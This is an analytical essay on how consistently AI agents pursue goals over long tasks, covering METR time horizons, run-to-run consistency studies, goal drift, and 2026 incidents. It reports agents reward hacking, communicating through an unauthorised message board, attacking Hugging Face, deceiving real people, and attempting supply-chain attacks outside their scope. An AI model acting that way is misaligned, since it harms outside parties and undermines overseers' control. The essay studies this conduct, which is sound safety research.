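Most preference experiments ask for one choice at a time, so they can't show whether a model keeps to a goal over hundreds of steps. For long tasks, it matters whether the steps within a single run all serve the same goal and whether repeated runs end the same way. An agent, meaning a model that acts on its own through tools, could pursue one goal throughout a run and still choose a different one the next time. Most tests compare repeated runs, because checking outcomes is easier than judging whether a long series of actions serves one goal.

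### Time horizons

The best-known measure of performance on long tasks comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying people to do it, and runs each agent six times on every task. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%. Both are measured in human working time, and agents usually finish several times faster.

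If *h* is an agent's 50% horizon and *t* is the time a human needs, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

The larger β is, the more sharply success falls as tasks get longer. β equals ln 4 divided by the logarithm of the ratio between the two horizons. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizons that METR's data file contained in October 2026, and the last three columns of the table follow from the formula.

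| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on 10-minute tasks | On 1-hour tasks | On 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 93% | 77% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 95% | 81% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 93% | 81% | 56% |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew 2.4 times and the 80% horizon only 1.4 times. The newer model does much better on eight-hour tasks but no better on ten-minute ones, and still fails about one short task in fourteen. These three months may not be typical, and the 95% confidence intervals for Opus 4.6 are too wide to compare the two growth rates reliably. They run from 5.3 to 60.6 hours at the 50% level and from 27 to 170 minutes at the 80% level. Over the whole series, METR finds the two trends very similar and expects horizons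 at higher levels of reliability to follow them.

When METR (2026) introduced the current set of tasks, it estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is six times its 80% horizon, a gap of about 2.6 doublings, or eleven months. If both horizons keep doubling at that pace, agents will be able to do 80% of tasks of a given length about a year after they can do half of them.

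The series can't yet show whether this holds for the newest models. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and as of October 2026 its last logged update was from May.

Rising time horizons are some evidence that agents keep to their goals for longer. METR's long tasks resemble debugging a complex system, where each repair uncovers a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. An agent that lost track of its goal would rarely finish one of METR's long tasks. Failures are weaker evidence about goals, since an agent may pursue the right goal throughout but lack the skill to reach it.

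The 80% horizon also doesn't measure consistency between runs. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and varied on the rest. The tasks it always failed contribute only bias. If it passed the varying tasks half the time, each of those has an error of 0.5, made up of a bias² of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25. Across all three groups, the average error is 0.5 and the average variance is 0.083, so error-incoherence is 0.083/0.5, or about 0.17. No other pass rate on the varying tasks would make it noticeably higher.

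Most of GPT-5's measured error on tasks near its time horizon was the same on every attempt. Six runs will miss some variation, because an agent that succeeds nine times in ten will pass all six about half the time. Pass-or-fail scoring also hides differences between failed runs. METR publishes its raw data, so anyone could repeat the calculation by model and task length. This would test the finding of Hägele and colleagues on much longer tasks than theirs.

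### Consistency across repeated runs

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured consistency directly by running each of 15 models five times on every task in two benchmarks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 airline tasks that earlier work had cleared of errors.

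If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

Consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

The outcome consistency score is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. With five runs, it is 0.36 if one run differs from the rest and 0.04 if they split three to two. Averaged over the tasks, outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the most recent ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they know more ways to solve a problem.

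Their formula is another possible explanation. A small model that fails a task in all five runs scores 1, while a larger model that solves it in three of five scores 0.04, although most people would prefer the larger model. The score therefore penalises a model for beginning to solve tasks it used to fail, much as error-incoherence does. Comparing models only on tasks that both usually solve would remove most of this effect.

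The researchers set the temperature to zero for every model that supported it, so much of the variation came from sources other than random sampling, such as rounding differences that depend on how busy a server is. They also found that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order. The changes in order matter to an auditor who has to check each step, but they are weak evidence of whether the agent kept to its goal, because a person might also search before calculating one day and do the reverse the next.

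Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents' overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months in which their abilities improved rapidly. The reliability score combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well an agent judges its own chance of success. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Recent models were better at judging their own chances, and the most capable model from each company broke the fewest rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity. The study used one set-up per benchmark, and a different one might give a different profile.

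A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) produced much steadier results on a far longer task. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and told OpenAI's models to gain control of one part of it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median run as 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The instructions contained only the objective, so the agents had to keep to it for most of a day or longer while devising and testing their own approaches.

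Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. The result also comes from a single task with a narrow objective. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake let the models start further inside it than AISI had intended. By the formula above, GPT-5.6 Sol was also perfectly consistent, because it failed every time. The task went from out of reach to routine between two generations of model. Perhaps a model of intermediate ability would have succeeded in some runs and failed in others. If so, variation between runs occurs mostly on tasks at the edge of what a model can do, and it will move to longer tasks as models improve.

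### Goal drift and persona drift

An agent can also start with the right goal and gradually drift from it. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal, then either exposed them to competing goals or had them first pursue another goal as a means to the assigned one. They measured drift as departure from a neutral baseline. Every agent tended to drift more when the task required it to adapt over a long period and when somebody put it under pressure. Agents of different capability varied widely in how well they kept to the goal.

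The researchers traced some of the drift to pattern-matching, which influenced the agent more as it processed more text. Suppose an agent has to cut a company's energy use and must first raise money for new equipment. After two hundred steps of raising money, the most natural continuation of the record is another such step. This can happen without any change in the agent's goal, because a language model continues the text in front of it.

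Drift of this kind would count as bias if every run moved towards the same habit, and as variance if runs moved in different directions or at different times. The average departure from a baseline doesn't distinguish the two. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a successor study that used the same code, raises the same concern about newer systems, arguing that pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goals. It also cites Vending-Bench, where models manage a simulated vending machine business and even capable ones could fail catastrophically in runs of more than 20 million tokens.

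Some researchers expect these weaknesses to fade. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, argue that scale and training both push models towards coherence. Their evidence on scale comes largely from the preference results of Mazeika and colleagues and the wellbeing measures of Ren and colleagues. On training, they point out that developers now teach models to recognise what they don't know, to give the same answer when only an irrelevant cue changes, and to keep a stable character. They add that long tasks favour stability, because an agent that meets a setback has to decide whether to persist, change approach or ask for help. Where many agents work together, each also has to be predictable enough for the others to plan around it.

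The same researchers concede that current models don't yet keep a stable persona (the character a model presents). They cite three studies in which personas drifted over long dialogues or work sessions, and another in which models complied more readily with harmful requests the further they were from their usual persona. Their argument about training is therefore a forecast. The part of their argument about scale also rests on short choices and ratings, which can't support conclusions about long tasks without further evidence.

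An experiment by Jhaveri and colleagues suggests how a long task could make runs diverge. They repeatedly rejected the answers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, without altering its internals. The model expressed more frustration and broke more rules, reading an answer key 38 percentage points more often. Additional training on its own narrated solutions reduced both effects. The researchers use "functional welfare" for states, such as this frustration, that track how well a model is doing relative to its goals. They leave open whether the model feels anything.

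If setbacks change how a model behaves, chance matters more in a long task than in a short one. In one run the model might succeed at an early step and continue normally, while in another it fails, is rejected several times and starts looking for shortcuts. Small random differences would grow, as they must for the random share of error to rise with length. This is only a possible mechanism. The results are preliminary and come from one model, and the researchers did not compare how much runs vary with and without rejection.

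### Sustained action in the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but they communicated through an unauthorised message board. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days in total at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack.

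Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scoring worked. This sustained pursuit of one goal looks more like large-scale reward hacking, the kind of failure that Hägele and colleagues singled out, than like an agent drifting off task to read poetry.

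Individual agents nevertheless differed. If about 700 of 1,200 joined in, the share was 58%, and the variance of participation as a yes-or-no outcome was 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25. Which agents took part would have looked close to random, even though the group as a whole pursued one goal for days. The calculation is rough because the agents were not independent attempts at one task. They read each other's messages, and a message can recruit an agent that would otherwise have done its own work. The record is also imperfect, since about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed.

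AISI had its own incident the same month. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of the runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Of the 19 such actions AISI counted, 17 came from Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* attributes the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. It described one Mythos 5 run as the clearest example it had seen of an agent behaving in a sustained, potentially deceptive way towards a real person without being specifically instructed to.

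Models acted outside their limits in ten of AISI's 122 runs (8%), and nine of those ten runs were Mythos 5's. The 122 runs covered seven models, but AISI's published summary doesn't say how many runs each model had. If they were split evenly, at about 17 each, Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in about half of its runs. Its actual rate could be lower or higher.

### Purposeful acts in a minority of runs

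Incidents can't establish how often such behaviour occurs, so AISI built a simulation to measure it. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, placed OpenAI models in simulated cybersecurity tests in which every earlier attempt had failed and the internet seemed to be available by accident. Another AI model simulated the computers and people the agent dealt with, so no real systems or people were at risk. The researchers generated 100 scenarios, ran each five times, and switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity.

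The most serious act Souly and colleagues looked for was an attempt to plant harmful code in outside software unrelated to the test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports such attempts in 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the still older GPT-5.5. Souly and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios, and they regard the rates as lower bounds because some runs reached their limit before the agent had finished an earlier stage.

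Before an agent could commit that act, it had to notice an opportunity, prepare, and deceive someone outside the test, and it sometimes tried again after a refusal. Most of a run could serve a single purpose. Under the bias–variance method, most of this error would still count as random, because if each run is scored as a pass or a fail, as on the software tests, error-incoherence equals the share of runs without the act.

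| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with the gravest act | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Bias² | 0.004 | 0.085 |
| Variance | 0.059 | 0.207 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.94 | 0.71 |

Any act that occurs in fewer than half of the runs counts as mostly variance, however deliberate it is when it occurs. The measure depends on how often the act occurs, not on how methodically the agent carries it out. An agent that loses its place and an agent that spends a hundred steps deceiving a stranger would get the same score if they went wrong equally often. These points are inferred from the definitions, and neither Hägele and colleagues nor Souly and colleagues make them.

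The table also shows that GPT-6 Astra has more variance and much more bias than GPT-5.6 Sol but lower error-incoherence, which depends on the ratio of the two. By this measure, the model that commits the act more often is more coherent. That is defensible, since a habit is more coherent than a lapse, and it agrees with the view that a consistently pursued wrong goal would show up as bias. However, the habit would show up as bias only after it had become common.

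The values 0.94 and 0.71 are upper limits because they assume the act was equally likely in every scenario. If GPT-6 Astra had committed the act in every run of 29.2% of the scenarios and in no run of the others, its variance within each scenario would be zero and all the error would be bias. The real case lies between these extremes. Separate results for each scenario's five runs would allow a proper calculation, but the published rates combine them.

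This weakens the forum commenter's argument that mostly random failures are some evidence against a capable model having a wrong goal. The argument still applies to a goal that a model pursues in every run, but not to one it takes up only in some runs, which the simulation suggests can happen.

Ambiguous instructions seem to be part of the reason that only some runs took this route. The original instructions listed the parts of the network that were in scope but did not mention the internet. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behaviour in early tests and added one sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope. The most serious act occurred in 26 of 50 runs without that sentence and 4 of 49 with it. Much of the variation therefore reflected how the model filled a gap in its instructions, as Graham and colleagues would predict, but a clear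 rule did not eliminate the behaviour.

In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated message, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. It treated this as approval in 44% of runs, and the later steps in each run followed from how it interpreted the message. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission.

GPT-6 Astra could pursue a goal consistently even when its reasoning about the situation was inconsistent. It sometimes classified a target as out of scope and attacked it anyway, and it often described the same target as real at one point in a run and as simulated at another. A test that looked for contradictions in what the model wrote would have rated these runs incoherent, but a test of whether its actions served one goal would have rated many of them coherent.

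The rates are a less reliable comparison between models than they appear. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may see no harm in an attack, and GPT-6 Astra raised the possibility of a simulation more often than the older models did. Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the increase, but reply that the model also attacked targets it had described as probably real, and that it broke its instructions whether or not the setting was real.

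By contrast, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Based on tests in the model's system card, including a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it describes the model as better at staying within its authorised scope. Both sets of results could be right, because OpenAI's tests draw largely on ordinary work, while Souly and colleagues looked for the situations most likely to provoke the behaviour and began each one after a string of failures. A newer model could stay within bounds more often on everyday tasks but go further beyond them when it is stuck.
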